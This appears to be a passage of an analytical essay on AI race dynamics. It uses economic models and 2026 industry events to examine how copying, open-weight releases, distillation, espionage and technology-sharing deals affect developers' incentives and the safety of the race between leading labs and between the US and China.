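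The minimum speed for a leader that only slows down changes even more. In Gan's calibration, the leader stays ahead as long as it devotes about 0.86% of its compute to making AI more capable, compared with 50% at full speed. If it devotes only 0.5%, and a quarter of its compute goes to safety research, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. But if the follower's research runs at 53% of the leader's speed, the same formula gives a minimum of about 14%.

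Chinese developers have 11% of American compute, and the ratio is even higher between individual companies, so it would take a very large adjustment to get down to 1.7%. There are reasons to adjust the ratio downwards. Compute may overstate what Chinese developers could do alone, if their research relies on American models and training data in ways that would gradually stop working. They might also spend a smaller share of their compute on research.

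Once research accelerates, the timing of the leader's slowdown also matters. Gan compared several rules for American companies while the follower raced on, and recorded the shortest catch-up time before the leader finished. With no rule, it was 9.9 months. When companies devoted 5% of their compute to capability research and 25% to safety throughout, it was 4.5 months. Under a monthly limit on risk, it was 1.5 months, although the leader never lost its lead. A risk limit slows the leader most near the end, when the systems are most dangerous, and by then the follower's research is fast enough to close the remaining gap in weeks.

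## Why invest in a lead that will be copied, and why give designs away?

The gap equation takes each developer's research speed as given. But a leader that expects rivals to copy its next model may spend less on it, or may have to spend more to stay ahead. Developers also influence how much others can copy. For instance, Moonshot publishes its weights, while Anthropic keeps its weights private and sells access to Claude.

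### Two effects on the incentive to invest

Copying lowers the return to being first, because a lead earns money for less time. It also brings rivals closer, and a leader with a close rival earns little if it doesn't improve, so it may have more to gain from pulling ahead again. *On the Competitive Pressure Created by the Diffusion of Innovations* (Mookherjee and Ray, 1991) models both effects. A single leader adopts a series of cost-cutting innovations. Followers cannot innovate, but their production costs fall towards the leader's at a constant rate, just as δ closes the capability gap.

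Which effect is stronger depends on how the firms compete for customers. Suppose the number of units customers buy is 100 minus the price, and the leader can cut its cost from 40 to 30 per unit. If the firms compete on price, the leader charges just under the follower's cost and takes the whole market. Against a follower with a cost of 60, it sells 40 units, so the cut adds 400 to its profit. If copying has brought the follower's cost down to 50, the leader has to charge 50. It then sells 50 units and gains 500 from the same cut, although its total profit is lower than when the follower's cost was 60. If the firms instead choose how much to produce and let the market set the price, the same drop in the follower's cost reduces the gain from 400 to 356, because a stronger follower takes some of the leader's sales.

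These figures ignore any copying after the cut. When Mookherjee and Ray modelled this copying under price competition, faster diffusion brought the leader's next innovation forward over some range of diffusion rates and delayed it over others. It never increased the total number of innovations. Under quantity competition, faster diffusion only reduced that number.

AI competition has elements of both price and quantity competition. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that usage on one marketplace shifts between open and closed models as their relative prices and capabilities change, which looks like price competition. A developer short of chips is closer to the quantity case, since it can serve only as many customers as its chips allow.

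### Cheaper progress and the cost of learning

Even if copying weakens incentives, each discovery benefits more firms. Michael Spence (1984), in *Cost Reduction, Competition, and Industry Performance*, modelled this by letting every firm benefit from a fraction θ of each rival's research. If *n* firms each do *m* units of research, each has the benefit of

m × [1 + θ(n − 1)]

Suppose four developers each need the benefit of 100 units of research. Without spillovers, they must do 400 units in total. If θ is 0.5, each needs to do only 40, for a total of 160, and if θ is 1, the total is 100. But at θ = 0.5, each extra unit a developer does also gives half a unit to each of its three rivals, so the developer gains less of an advantage. Progress is still faster than without spillovers unless each developer cuts its research by 60% or more. Spence concluded that subsidies could restore the incentive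 to do research while keeping the savings.

In Spence's model, firms benefit automatically from their rivals' research. In *Innovation and Learning*, Cohen and Levinthal (1989) introduced the idea of absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to learn from outside research, and argued that firms do research partly to build it. Spillovers can then increase an industry's research, because a firm that stops doing research also loses access to its rivals' discoveries.

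In the version of the gap equation where copying depends on the follower's own research (δ = ka), the follower's speed is

a + δG = a(1 + kG)

With the earlier figures (a = 1, δ = 13.3% and G = 29.4), each unit of research brings the follower 4.9 units of progress, one directly and 3.9 through copying. With a gap of 10 units, each unit of research would bring 2.3. If δ were fixed, each additional unit would bring only one unit of progress, whatever the gap. A follower whose ability to copy depends on its own research therefore has more reason to do research when the gap is larger, although the leader still has less reason to make discoveries.

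A follower can also be too far behind to learn. In *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, Aghion and Jaravel use an equation for countries with the same two parts, own innovation and a share of the gap. They note that this share may rise or fall as the gap widens, and that where absorptive capacity is very low, new knowledge elsewhere may not increase the incentive to build that capacity. Some laggards then never converge. A model with a single δ for all followers would leave out this possibility.

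### Level, or one step ahead

*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) examines what happens when the imitator can later take the lead. The simplest version of the model has two firms, which are either level or one step apart. When they are level, both do research to get ahead. When one is ahead, it stops doing research, because the largest possible lead is one step. The laggard tries to catch up, and must draw level before it can take the lead.

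A firm that chooses research effort *x* makes a breakthrough on average x times a year, at a cost that rises with the square of x. Write x₀ for the effort of each firm when they are level and x₁ for the laggard's effort. Imitation adds *h* to the laggard's chance of catching up, for a total rate of x₁ + h. Suppose that a firm earns 1 a year when ahead, 0.2 when level and nothing when behind, that effort x costs x²/2 a year, and that the interest rate *r* is 10%. In equilibrium,

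x₀²/2 + (r + h)x₀ = 1 − 0.2

x₁²/2 + (r + h + x₀)x₁ = 0.2 + x₀²/2

In the first equation, h appears next to the interest rate. A lead that others will soon copy is worth less for the same reason as a profit that arrives late, so x₀ falls as h rises. But the firms also spend more of their time level, because the laggard catches up sooner:

share of time level = (x₁ + h)/(2x₀ + x₁ + h)

The frontier advances only while the firms are level, when both are trying to advance it. Its average speed is 2x₀ times the share of time they spend level.

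| Imitation, h | Effort when level, x₀ | Laggard's effort, x₁ | Share of time level | Frontier steps per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.17 | 0.57 | 20% | 4.6 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 25% | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 34% | 5.5 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 51% | 5.9 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 75% | 5.3 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 91% | 3.5 |

Some imitation makes the frontier advance faster, because the firms are level more often, and that is when they compete hardest. With a lot of imitation, they are nearly always level but hardly try to get ahead, since a lead would vanish within months.

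In this example, total research, including the laggard's efforts to catch up, falls steadily as imitation increases, because copying replaces some of the laggard's work. If breakthroughs are rare, total research can rise at first. For example, with all profits a hundredth as large, raising h from 0 to 0.01 increases total research by about 6%, although far more imitation would reduce it again.

In the full model, where leads can be of any size, leaders do some research, but less than firms that are level with each other. Aghion and colleagues solved the model numerically and found that a little imitation nearly always raised growth. The exceptions were industries where the two firms' products were almost perfect substitutes.

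The three leading American companies are only weeks apart, which is close to the level state. Chinese followers fit the model less well. In the model, imitation speeds up progress at the frontier because the imitator can then compete to make the next step, but a follower whose own research is much weaker than the leader's gets closer without ever catching up. It can still put pressure on the leader through prices, as in Mookherjee and Ray's model.

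A short lead can also be worth having. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) puts the cost of a release at between a few tenths of a percent and a few percent of the frontier developers' combined annual revenue. A developer could recover a cost of 1% by gaining an extra 4% of the market for three months, before the expense of serving customers. The leader in sales changes less often than the leader in test scores, and Anthropic had the highest revenue in 106 of the 116 weeks in the paper's data. The paper treats releases as a race to pre-empt rivals, in which a firm would rather jump ahead or fall back than stay level with its rivals.

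### Waiting for somebody else to go first

A developer can also wait for a rival to try a new technology, then copy it if it works. Economists first studied the timing of adoption without copying. *On the diffusion of new technology* (Reinganum, 1981) models two identical firms that can buy the same innovation. A firm that adopts early takes profit from the other, while a firm that waits pays less to adopt.

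Suppose two firms each earn 4 a year with the old technology. A sole adopter earns 12 and leaves the other with 2, and if both adopt, each earns 5. Adoption costs 60 today, and the cost falls by about 39% a year. At an interest rate of 10%, one firm adopts after 3.0 years and the other after 5.0. The identical firms adopt at different times because adoption adds 8 a year to the first firm's profit but only 3 to the second's. Reinganum (1981), in *Market Structure and the Diffusion of New Technology*, found the same staggered pattern with many firms.

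This result requires both firms to commit to their dates in advance. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) lets them watch each other and change their plans. Each wants to be the firm that adopts at 3.0 years, so each tries to move slightly before the other until going first is no better than going second. In the example, the first firm therefore adopts after only 1.0 year, while the second still waits until 5.0. Each firm's earnings over the whole future are then worth about 37 today, compared with 47 for the first firm and 40 for the second under binding dates. If going first brings only a small gain, Fudenberg and Tirole found that both firms may instead adopt together at a late date.

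Copying adds a reason to wait when nobody knows whether a technology works. Suppose a test costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. A success is worth V to any firm that has the technology, plus an extra M to the firm that had it first. The firm that goes first expects p(V + M) − c. A firm that waits pays the same cost, but only if the technology has worked for its rival, so it expects p(V − c). Going first is better if

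p > c/(M + c)

With c = 10 and M = 12, the technology needs a 45% chance of success. If faster copying shortens the lead and cuts M to 3, it needs a 77% chance. If imitation costs 65% as much as innovation, the average in Mansfield's study of new products, the required chance with M = 12 rises from 45% to 54%.

*The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) describes a fuller model in which firms also switch from racing to go first to waiting for each other once the chance of success falls below a critical value. Around that value, a slightly lower chance of success can make both firms better off, because they stop rushing. Hoppe also reports evidence from 50 markets, where almost half of the pioneers failed and late entrants did better on average.

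So fast diffusion should discourage risky new research directions more than further work on methods that already succeed. A developer that expects a larger training run to succeed has little reason to let a rival try first. It has more reason to wait for a rival to test an unproven architecture, but if every developer waits, nobody tests it.

### When opening a model pays

So far, developers have had no choice about being copied. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) lets each developer choose whether to open its model or keep it closed. A developer that opens its model gains outside contributions, such as bug fixes and improvements, and a reputation that helps it recruit. Its rivals gain too, because they can study and build on the model. Each developer's payoff is its own capability minus that of its best rival.

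A developer therefore opens its model if

its own gain > the rise in its best rival's capability

The rival that is best after the release may not be the one that was best before. Gains by the other rivals don't affect the decision.

Take three developers with capabilities of 100, 95 and 70. Suppose that opening brings any of them 3 points, and that the others learn more the further behind they are:

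| Developer that opens | Own gain | A gains | B gains | C gains | Rise in best rival | Opens? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (100) | 3 | – | 6 | 15 | 6 (B) | No |
| B (95) | 3 | 4 | – | 12 | 4 (A) | No |
| C (70) | 3 | 1 | 2 | – | 1 (A) | Yes |

C opens because A has little to learn from C. C rises to 73 and A to 101, so C's deficit shrinks from 30 to 28. If A opened, it would reach 103, but B would reach 101, and A's lead would shrink from 5 to 2. In this example, each developer's choice is best whatever the others do, so the only equilibrium is for C to open and for A and B to stay closed. C's release also reduces A's lead over B from 5 to 4, because B learns more from it than A does.

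Mladenovic and colleagues also consider developers that can open their models partially. Suppose a full release by A would add 3 points to A's own score, 2 to the score of a rival at 95, and 12 to that of a rival at 88, and that a partial release gives everyone a proportional share of these gains. At first A gains faster than its best rival. At 70% of a full release, both rivals reach 96.4. A stops there, because with any further opening the rival that started at 88 would take the lead among the rivals, and it gains four times as fast as A.

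When developers can open their designs partially, there is always an equilibrium in which no developer randomises. When each must be fully open or fully closed and there are many developers, it can be very hard to determine whether any equilibrium includes an open developer, but standard software can handle small cases.

Oddly, a developer in the middle loses nothing in the model when its release helps another developer overtake it. Suppose a fourth developer, D, starts at 65 and gains 10 points from C's release. D reaches 75 and overtakes C, but C's payoff doesn't change because it depends only on the gap to A. Real developers might well care about being overtaken. Moonshot built Kimi K2 on DeepSeek's published architecture, and the two compete for many of the same users and investors.

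Revenue is the largest omission. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) includes it by having a developer that opens its model exchange direct revenue for reputation. If a point of relative capability is worth *w* in money, the condition with revenue becomes

w × (own gain − rise in best rival) > revenue lost by opening

In the example, C gains a net 2 points by opening its model, so it would keep the model closed if opening it cost more than 2w in sales.

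The model also ignores misuse and safety, including Nick Bostrom's argument that openness can make a race closer. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) addresses misuse by modelling release after development, where the value of withholding depends on what attackers could obtain elsewhere and on whether defenders use the extra time. Mladenovic and colleagues suggest that later versions of their model should allow developers to be unsure how much they or their rivals would gain.

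### When selling access pays

A developer that keeps its weights but sells access can still lose part of its lead through distillation. The condition for selling access follows from the same reasoning. Suppose each unit of lead over the best rival is worth w a month. Without sales, the developer has a lead of G units, worth wG. With sales, it earns a profit of P a month but loses L units of its lead through what buyers learn, so its payoff is P + w(G − L). Selling is better if

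P > wL

The gap equation gives a value for L. In the earlier example, the leader advances 3.9 units a month faster than the follower's own research, and the gap settles at 3.9/δ. If access to the leader's model raises δ from 10% to 13.3%, the gap settles at 29.4 units instead of 39, so L is 9.6. With an illustrative profit of $500 million a month, selling pays if a unit of lead is worth less than about $52 million a month. Selling is more attractive to a developer that needs money soon, because the profit starts at once while the lead shrinks gradually.

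Sales can also strengthen the leader's research. The profits pay for chips, and Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that contact with real users has become an important source of further improvement, which could favour closed developers. In the example, if selling made the leader about 26% faster, its lead would be as large as without sales, so L would be zero and any profit would justify selling.

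*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) contains a similar comparison, in which an established developer's disclosures reduce an entrant's costs. In one case, the established developer keeps its customer only if it has learned at least as much from serving that customer as the entrant has learned from the disclosures.

L also depends on what other developers sell. If three companies offer similar models and only one withdraws its model, a follower can train on the other two models, so the company that withdraws gives up its profit and protects very little of its lead. All three might be better off if they withdrew together, even though each does better by selling.

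### What developers did in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google kept the weights of their best models private and sold access, while trailing developers such as Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Amazon released theirs. This pattern is consistent with both conditions.

It is weak evidence for the opening condition, though, because considering revenue alone leads to the same prediction. A trailing developer loses little by opening a model that few customers would pay much for. A better test would be a developer near the frontier that doesn't depend on selling access, since opening its model would teach its rivals a lot without losing it much revenue.

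Meta was in that position when it released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (Lambert, 2026) recommends the letter in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained the decision as one of the clearest statements of why a company would release its weights. Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, and that opening any one model would not give away a large advantage in such a competitive field. The first reason supports the revenue explanation. The second could fit the opening condition, if a rival that is already close has little left to learn.

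Moonshot's openness is harder to explain by its position alone. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind the frontier when Moonshot released its weights. In the three-developer example, a follower this near the frontier stays closed, because the leader would learn too much from it if it opened. Moonshot may gain more from openness than the example assumes. Interconnects says the impression of keeping up with the frontier is crucial to Chinese developers' fundraising and adoption, and expected these companies to be the first to face funding difficulties, possibly before the end of 2026. If funding runs short, revenue should matter more to them, and some may close their best models.

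Google and OpenAI have also released open models, the Gemma family and gpt-oss, while keeping their most capable ones closed. This resembles partial opening. A weaker open model can attract outside developers without revealing much to the nearest rival.

The selling condition fits what the leading companies do, but it is hard to test because nobody outside them knows how they value a lead. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have also tightened their safeguards against Chinese distillation, which is hard to explain if only the best rival matters. In that case, OpenAI would worry about what Anthropic and Google learn from its models but could ignore Moonshot until it overtook both. The companies must therefore care about something else, perhaps national competition, misuse or losing customers to cheaper models.

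Misuse matters in some release decisions. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as a case study of releasing a model early to defenders only, which leaves attackers one generation behind. To limit misuse, a company may turn down sales even when P is greater than wL.

A developer could also hold back a finished model to keep commercial rivals from learning from it. When Aghion and colleagues allowed leaders to shelve an innovation for this reason, leaders sometimes did so, but never when the innovation put them only one step ahead. By that reasoning, companies as close together as the three American leaders would usually release their finished models, and a company with a much larger lead would be more likely to keep its best model to itself.

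## Does faster diffusion make a race safer or more dangerous?

A developer deciding whether to open its model or sell access thinks mainly about its own lead and revenue, but its decision also affects how much risk other developers take. Faster diffusion leaves the leader less room for precautions, but it also gives the losers more of the benefits, which weakens the reason to rush.

### Two channels with opposite effects

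In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety level is s = G/e, the capability gap divided by enmity. Start from their formula with G = 0.4 and e = 0.8, and suppose that diffusion halves the gap, the stake in winning, or both:

| What diffusion halves | G | e | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| The gap | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
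| The stake in winning | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |

The leader becomes safer if enmity falls by a larger percentage than the gap. The numbers here are only an illustration, and Armstrong and colleagues did not make this comparison.

The gap equation gives one reason to expect the two effects to cancel. With both developers' research speeds fixed, the gap settles at (v − a)/δ, so doubling the diffusion rate δ halves the gap. If copying continues at the same rate after somebody wins, the losers also wait half as long for the technology. If their loss is proportional to that wait, enmity halves too and the leader's safety stays the same. But enmity would fall by less if the winner could use its lead to do something irreversible, such as disarming a rival, or if the losers feared the winner's intentions more than they minded missing out on the technology.

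For faster diffusion to make leaders hurry less, they also have to believe that the benefits will spread. An article in Lawfare argues that the spread of knowledge undermines the idea of an AI race, because a leader that speeds up often helps its competitors catch up. A leader that accepted this would have less reason to hurry, unless it planned to cut off all copying just before the finish.

The calculation leaves out the time safety research takes, the spread of safety methods and the arrival of new developers. It also assumes that the leader knows the size of the gap and that a follower can't win from too far behind. Dropping any of these simplifications can change the answer.

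### Openness and the option to pause

Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, considered what would happen if developers promptly released their code and published their ideas. Everyone would have the same algorithms, so developers would differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them would be near the frontier in the final stage of the race.

Bostrom mainly worries that a leader in such a close race couldn't pause. Developers may be unable to build or test some safety mechanisms until the rest of the system works. If this takes six months, a leader whose nearest rival needs a year to catch up can do the work and stay ahead, but a leader whose rival needs only three months would be overtaken by a team that might be less careful. In a close race, a leader is also more likely to fall behind if it uses a safety method that weakens the system, for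 example by making it run a hundred times slower. Having more teams near the frontier also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

On the other hand, developers that expect to share fully in the benefits even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed before safety, and should find it easier to cooperate. Bostrom notes that it is difficult to combine this advantage with that of a protected lead. A developer could publish freely in the early years, when its ideas would have spread before the final stage anyway, and then stop in time to protect its lead. But if it can stop sharing whenever it likes, its rivals have no guarantee that it will share the technology that matters most.

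The effect of openness also depends on what developers share. Openness about capabilities lets governments and the public prepare and need not tell rivals how to build anything, but it can intensify the race by showing how close the rivals are. Bostrom considers openness about safety methods "unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. It lets outside researchers check the work, which may be especially valuable because developers can more easily fool themselves about a system's safety than about its performance.

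### When a laggard gambles

A shorter lead isn't always more dangerous. The draft paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn about a technology that could give one of them a decisive advantage. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker one that it understands better. A more powerful version improves its odds in the race but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both states. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without danger.

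A simplified version with illustrative numbers shows why a laggard might take the greater risk. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1. The laggard can build only a crude version of the technology. Deploying it gives the laggard a 40% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of achieving nothing. If the laggard expects to lose when it waits or achieves nothing, waiting is worth −e and deploying −0.1 − 0.5e, so it deploys if e is above 0.2.

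If the laggard catches up, it understands the crude version better, so the chance of disaster falls to 2% and the chance of winning rises to 48%. It also has an even chance of winning if it waits, so waiting is worth −0.5e. Deploying is worth −0.02 − 0.25e, which is better than waiting if e is above 0.08.

| Enmity, e | State that is behind | State that has caught up | Effect of catching up |
|---|---|---|---|
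| 0.05 | Waits | Waits | None |
| 0.15 | Waits | Deploys, with a 2% risk | More dangerous |
| 0.3 | Deploys, with a 10% risk | Deploys, with a 2% risk | Safer |

Stafford and colleagues proved that their full model has the same three ranges if the better-understood version is nearly safe, the riskier one is moderately dangerous, and knowledge grows either slowly enough or quickly enough. They compared the least risky equilibria, so real races could turn out worse.

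The risk depends on the laggard's chance of success as well as its hostility. A state so far behind that its technology would almost certainly fail has no reason to gamble, so the race is often safest then. Diffusion can make such a state capable enough to gamble, and the state becomes more careful only if it keeps catching up. Stafford and colleagues warn that greater openness could raise risk dramatically in this way, even though it would make some hostile rivals more careful by bringing them level with the leader.

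In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins, so the leader can ignore a follower that is too far behind. In practice, though, whether a distant follower is harmless depends on whether a crude system could win. That seems more plausible in a race to build a cyberweapon than in one where AI systems have to do years of research before anyone gains a decisive advantage.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* offers weak experimental evidence that people take more risks when they are behind. Its 338 participants played a version of the two-company race. After rounds in which both players had been careful, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of speeding by about a quarter. However, the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the effect was statistically significant only when they accounted for players' first-round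 choices. Among players who had just sped while their opponent took care, a lead slightly increased the estimated odds of speeding.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A leader might also persuade a follower to stop racing by offering to share technology. *The IAEA Solution*, a draft paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), models such a deal on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) provides some of that help.

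In the model, two states do research that could lead to transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. Neither knows how many discoveries it will take to get there. Each discovery is useful in itself, but research can also cause accidents that harm both states. The states can make a deal in which the laggard stops its research and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the leader's lead, G, stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

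The leader is then certain to reach the breakthrough first, while the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research. Accidents also become rarer, because only one state does research and it shares only what it has tested.

In some cases, the leader can persuade the laggard to stop racing only by sharing technology, even though paying it money would be simpler. If the leader promised regular payments, it would have no reason to keep making them once the laggard was too far behind to compete. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal. A single large payment doesn't work either, because the laggard could take the money and continue racing. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to honour the deal.

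Whether both states cooperate depends partly on the size of the gap between the leader and the laggard. If ordinary AI discoveries bring only small benefits, a large enough gap prevents a race, because the laggard either accepts a deal or gives up without one. If they bring larger benefits and the stakes of the final breakthrough are high, cooperation may require a gap that is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, both states keep the deal only when the gap is two discoveries. A laggard only one discovery behind would rather race, and a leader three or more ahead would rather stop sharing. If ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, no gap prevents a race.

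Neither side needs to monitor the other perfectly, but the leader needs some control over what spreads. It punishes a breach by withholding its discoveries, which is a weak threat if the laggard can copy them anyway. Distillation and theft could therefore make this kind of deal harder to reach, even though they spread some discoveries without a deal.

The nuclear precedent is encouraging but inconclusive. Stafford and Trager point out that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have done so, but they acknowledge that military alliances also discouraged proliferation. Some critics argue that civilian assistance helped spread weapons technology. This problem would be harder to solve in an AI deal, because a method that improves a model at harmless tasks often improves it at dangerous ones too.

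### What spying did in the atomic race

Theft is diffusion without the leader's consent, and the best-known case is Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. Ord (2022), a study of the atomic bomb's development, calls the spying a dramatic success. The online essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* examines what it achieved and what it might imply for AI.

Two spies separately gave the Soviet Union the American design for a plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists copied it for their first nuclear test in August 1949. The historian David Holloway estimates that spying saved them two or three years, since they could have built a bomb without it by 1951 or 1952. Another historian, Michael Gordin, questions whether spying saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen information so laboriously, but he agrees that it removed a great deal of uncertainty.

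The theft also weakened Western control over materials. The United States and its allies had tried to corner the world's supply of high-quality uranium ore. The Soviet Union's poorer ore made it slow and expensive to separate enough uranium for the simplest kind of bomb, but it was adequate for producing plutonium. Stolen AI methods could similarly weaken chip controls if they let a follower achieve more with the chips it has. According to the essay, spying will probably matter most if progress in AI depends on a few ideas that are easy to write down, and less if it comes mainly from using more computing power.

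Spying can also make rivals more hostile. The exposure of the spy Alan Nunn May in 1946 may have reduced the chance that countries would hand control of nuclear weapons to an international body. Theft can therefore lower G/e both by narrowing the gap and by raising enmity. In the example, halving the gap while raising enmity from 0.8 to 1 would cut the leader's safety from 0.5 to 0.2.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that spying would probably increase the risk from AI. Its author accepts that a closer race is sometimes safer in Stafford and colleagues' model, but expects the enmity caused by spying to matter more. This seems right for spying that the victim discovers. Undetected theft would narrow the gap without making anyone angrier, so its effect is harder to predict.

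Measures against spying also have drawbacks. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to notice that a system has dangerous flaws, and secrecy rules tend to outlast the reasons for them. Background checks could also send good researchers to less careful projects that don't require them. A reader commenting on the essay pointed out that a leader can use its lead for safety only if it knows it has one. Without information about its rivals, it might assume they are level with it and take few precautions. Developers can provide this information without any spying by revealing what their systems can do but not how they work. The same reader noted that a state that believes it is losing might turn to sabotage or war, which these models leave out.

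### Safety methods spread too

Developers also copy each other's safety methods, perhaps at a different rate than they copy capabilities. Suppose a follower reproduces a new capability after six months but takes nine to reproduce the method that makes it safe. For three months, it has the capability without the protection. Publishing the safety method immediately would remove this gap if the follower chose to use it. A spy who took only the capability would lengthen the gap.

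Bostrom expects safety research to be fairly open already, so publishing everything would speed up capability research more than safety research. This is a reason to publish safety methods specifically, but they can be hard to separate from capability research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that joint safety research could improve a rival's capabilities, either through its results or through the access it requires. For example, researchers estimating the damage AI-driven cyberattacks could do to a country may need detailed knowledge of that country's digital infrastructure.

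Better safety methods can also encourage developers to take more risks. In one example, Stafford and colleagues set enmity at 0.3 and varied the chance that a state would cause a disaster by deploying the most powerful version it could build. When the chance is above about 20%, neither state deploys while one is behind, and both deploy the weaker version if they draw level. When it is below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version. A safety improvement that reduces the chance from 21% to 16% can therefore make a disaster more likely overall. A small safety improvement is more likely to backfire when the rivals are on fairly good terms, because bitter enemies are willing to deploy the dangerous version anyway.

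When safety research becomes more productive, companies may put more computing power into capability research, but this doesn't always cancel the benefit. In Gan's three-company race, making safety research 25% more productive would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the companies kept the same pace. Instead, they raise the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%, so they lose about a quarter of the improvement.

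Close competition can also leave developers with fewer safety methods to share. *Against racing to AGI* points out that much safety research consists of evaluating and understanding the systems that exist at each level of capability, and a racing developer spends less time at each level.

Copying makes developers' designs more alike. A safety method that works on one model is more likely to work on another with the same architecture, but the two models are also more likely to share a flaw. Choi and colleagues find that firms are more likely to rush to deploy unsafe AI when their technologies are closely correlated.

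### More developers, more chances of disaster

Diffusion also lets in developers that couldn't have reached the frontier on their own. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, adding firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, the race can become self-defeating, meaning that firms keep racing even though each expects building AGI to do it more harm than good.

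Wioletta Dziuda, an economist who helped design the model, explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study finds* that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race, so it may as well try to win. When there are few firms, giving each one more resources can improve safety, because firms spend some of the extra on precautions. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources make catastrophe more likely. Copying that saves a firm money might have the same effect, so it could be helpful among a few developers and harmful among many.

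In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing companies, 75% with three and 81% with four. The increase comes entirely from companies speeding up to compete, since Gan assumes that extra companies would add no danger if everyone kept the same pace.

In reality, extra developers and users can add danger even if nobody hurries. If each of *n* actors independently has a probability *p* of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is

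1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 2%, this chance is about 6% for three actors and 33% for 20. If shared safety methods halved p to 1%, the chance with 20 actors would fall to about 18%, but with 40 actors it would again be about 33%.

How dangerous faster diffusion is depends on whether the technology makes attack or defence easier. Bostrom gives the example of an engineered microbe that is cheap to make and very expensive to protect against. If many independent groups could make one, somebody would probably release it eventually. Where defence is easier, wide access is less dangerous and also makes it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of AI.

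### Which effect is likely to win?

Diffusion makes a race safer if it reduces how much winning matters more than it reduces the lead, and if developers believe this before they decide how careful to be. It can also help when it lets a hostile, fairly capable laggard catch up with the leader. Keeping designs secret is safer when a careful leader needs months to finish its safety work, when the winner could make its advantage permanent, or when copying would turn a distant follower into a serious contender.

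Under these conditions, the effect of faster diffusion depends on the race. The leading American companies are only weeks apart, so faster diffusion can't shrink the lead much. If G is 0.02 and e is 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.025, and halving enmity raises it to only 0.05. The companies would have to share nearly all the rewards before the leader could risk being careful. This fits Gan's earlier result, in which companies slow down if they publish every capability finding immediately.

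Faster diffusion of capabilities probably makes the race between the United States and China more dangerous. The United States leads by several months, which is long enough for some safety work, but distillation and theft shorten that lead before the race is over. Enmity between the two governments also makes it hard for either to believe that the winner would share the benefits. The main exception would be if China were far enough behind to feel desperate but still able to deploy something dangerous. Helping it catch up could then be safer than holding it back, though reducing enmity would be safer in either case.

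## What changes when rivals cannot see each other's capabilities?

A developer's methods can reach its rivals within months while its best system stays hidden, so the rivals are unsure how far behind they are. That uncertainty affects how much risk they take, whether they stop when others stop, and whether they keep agreements.

### Models that developers keep to themselves

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered two internal models, and the company had no plan to release the stronger one, "Model 2", according to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic describing Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". The improvement over Mythos 5 was smaller than the improvement from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

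The difference may have grown since then. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates, who say that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some people there want to reserve future frontier models for internal use. The sources are anonymous, and some want to stop training new models altogether, which could bias their accounts. But published results support the claim about capability. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematics problems.

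This secrecy is only partial. Rivals know that stronger models exist and can read some of their results, but they can't test the models. Outside evaluators sometimes see more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how the AI evaluation organisation gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A realistic model of competition would therefore give each developer a rough estimate of its rivals' capabilities.

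### Is it safer to know a rival's strength?
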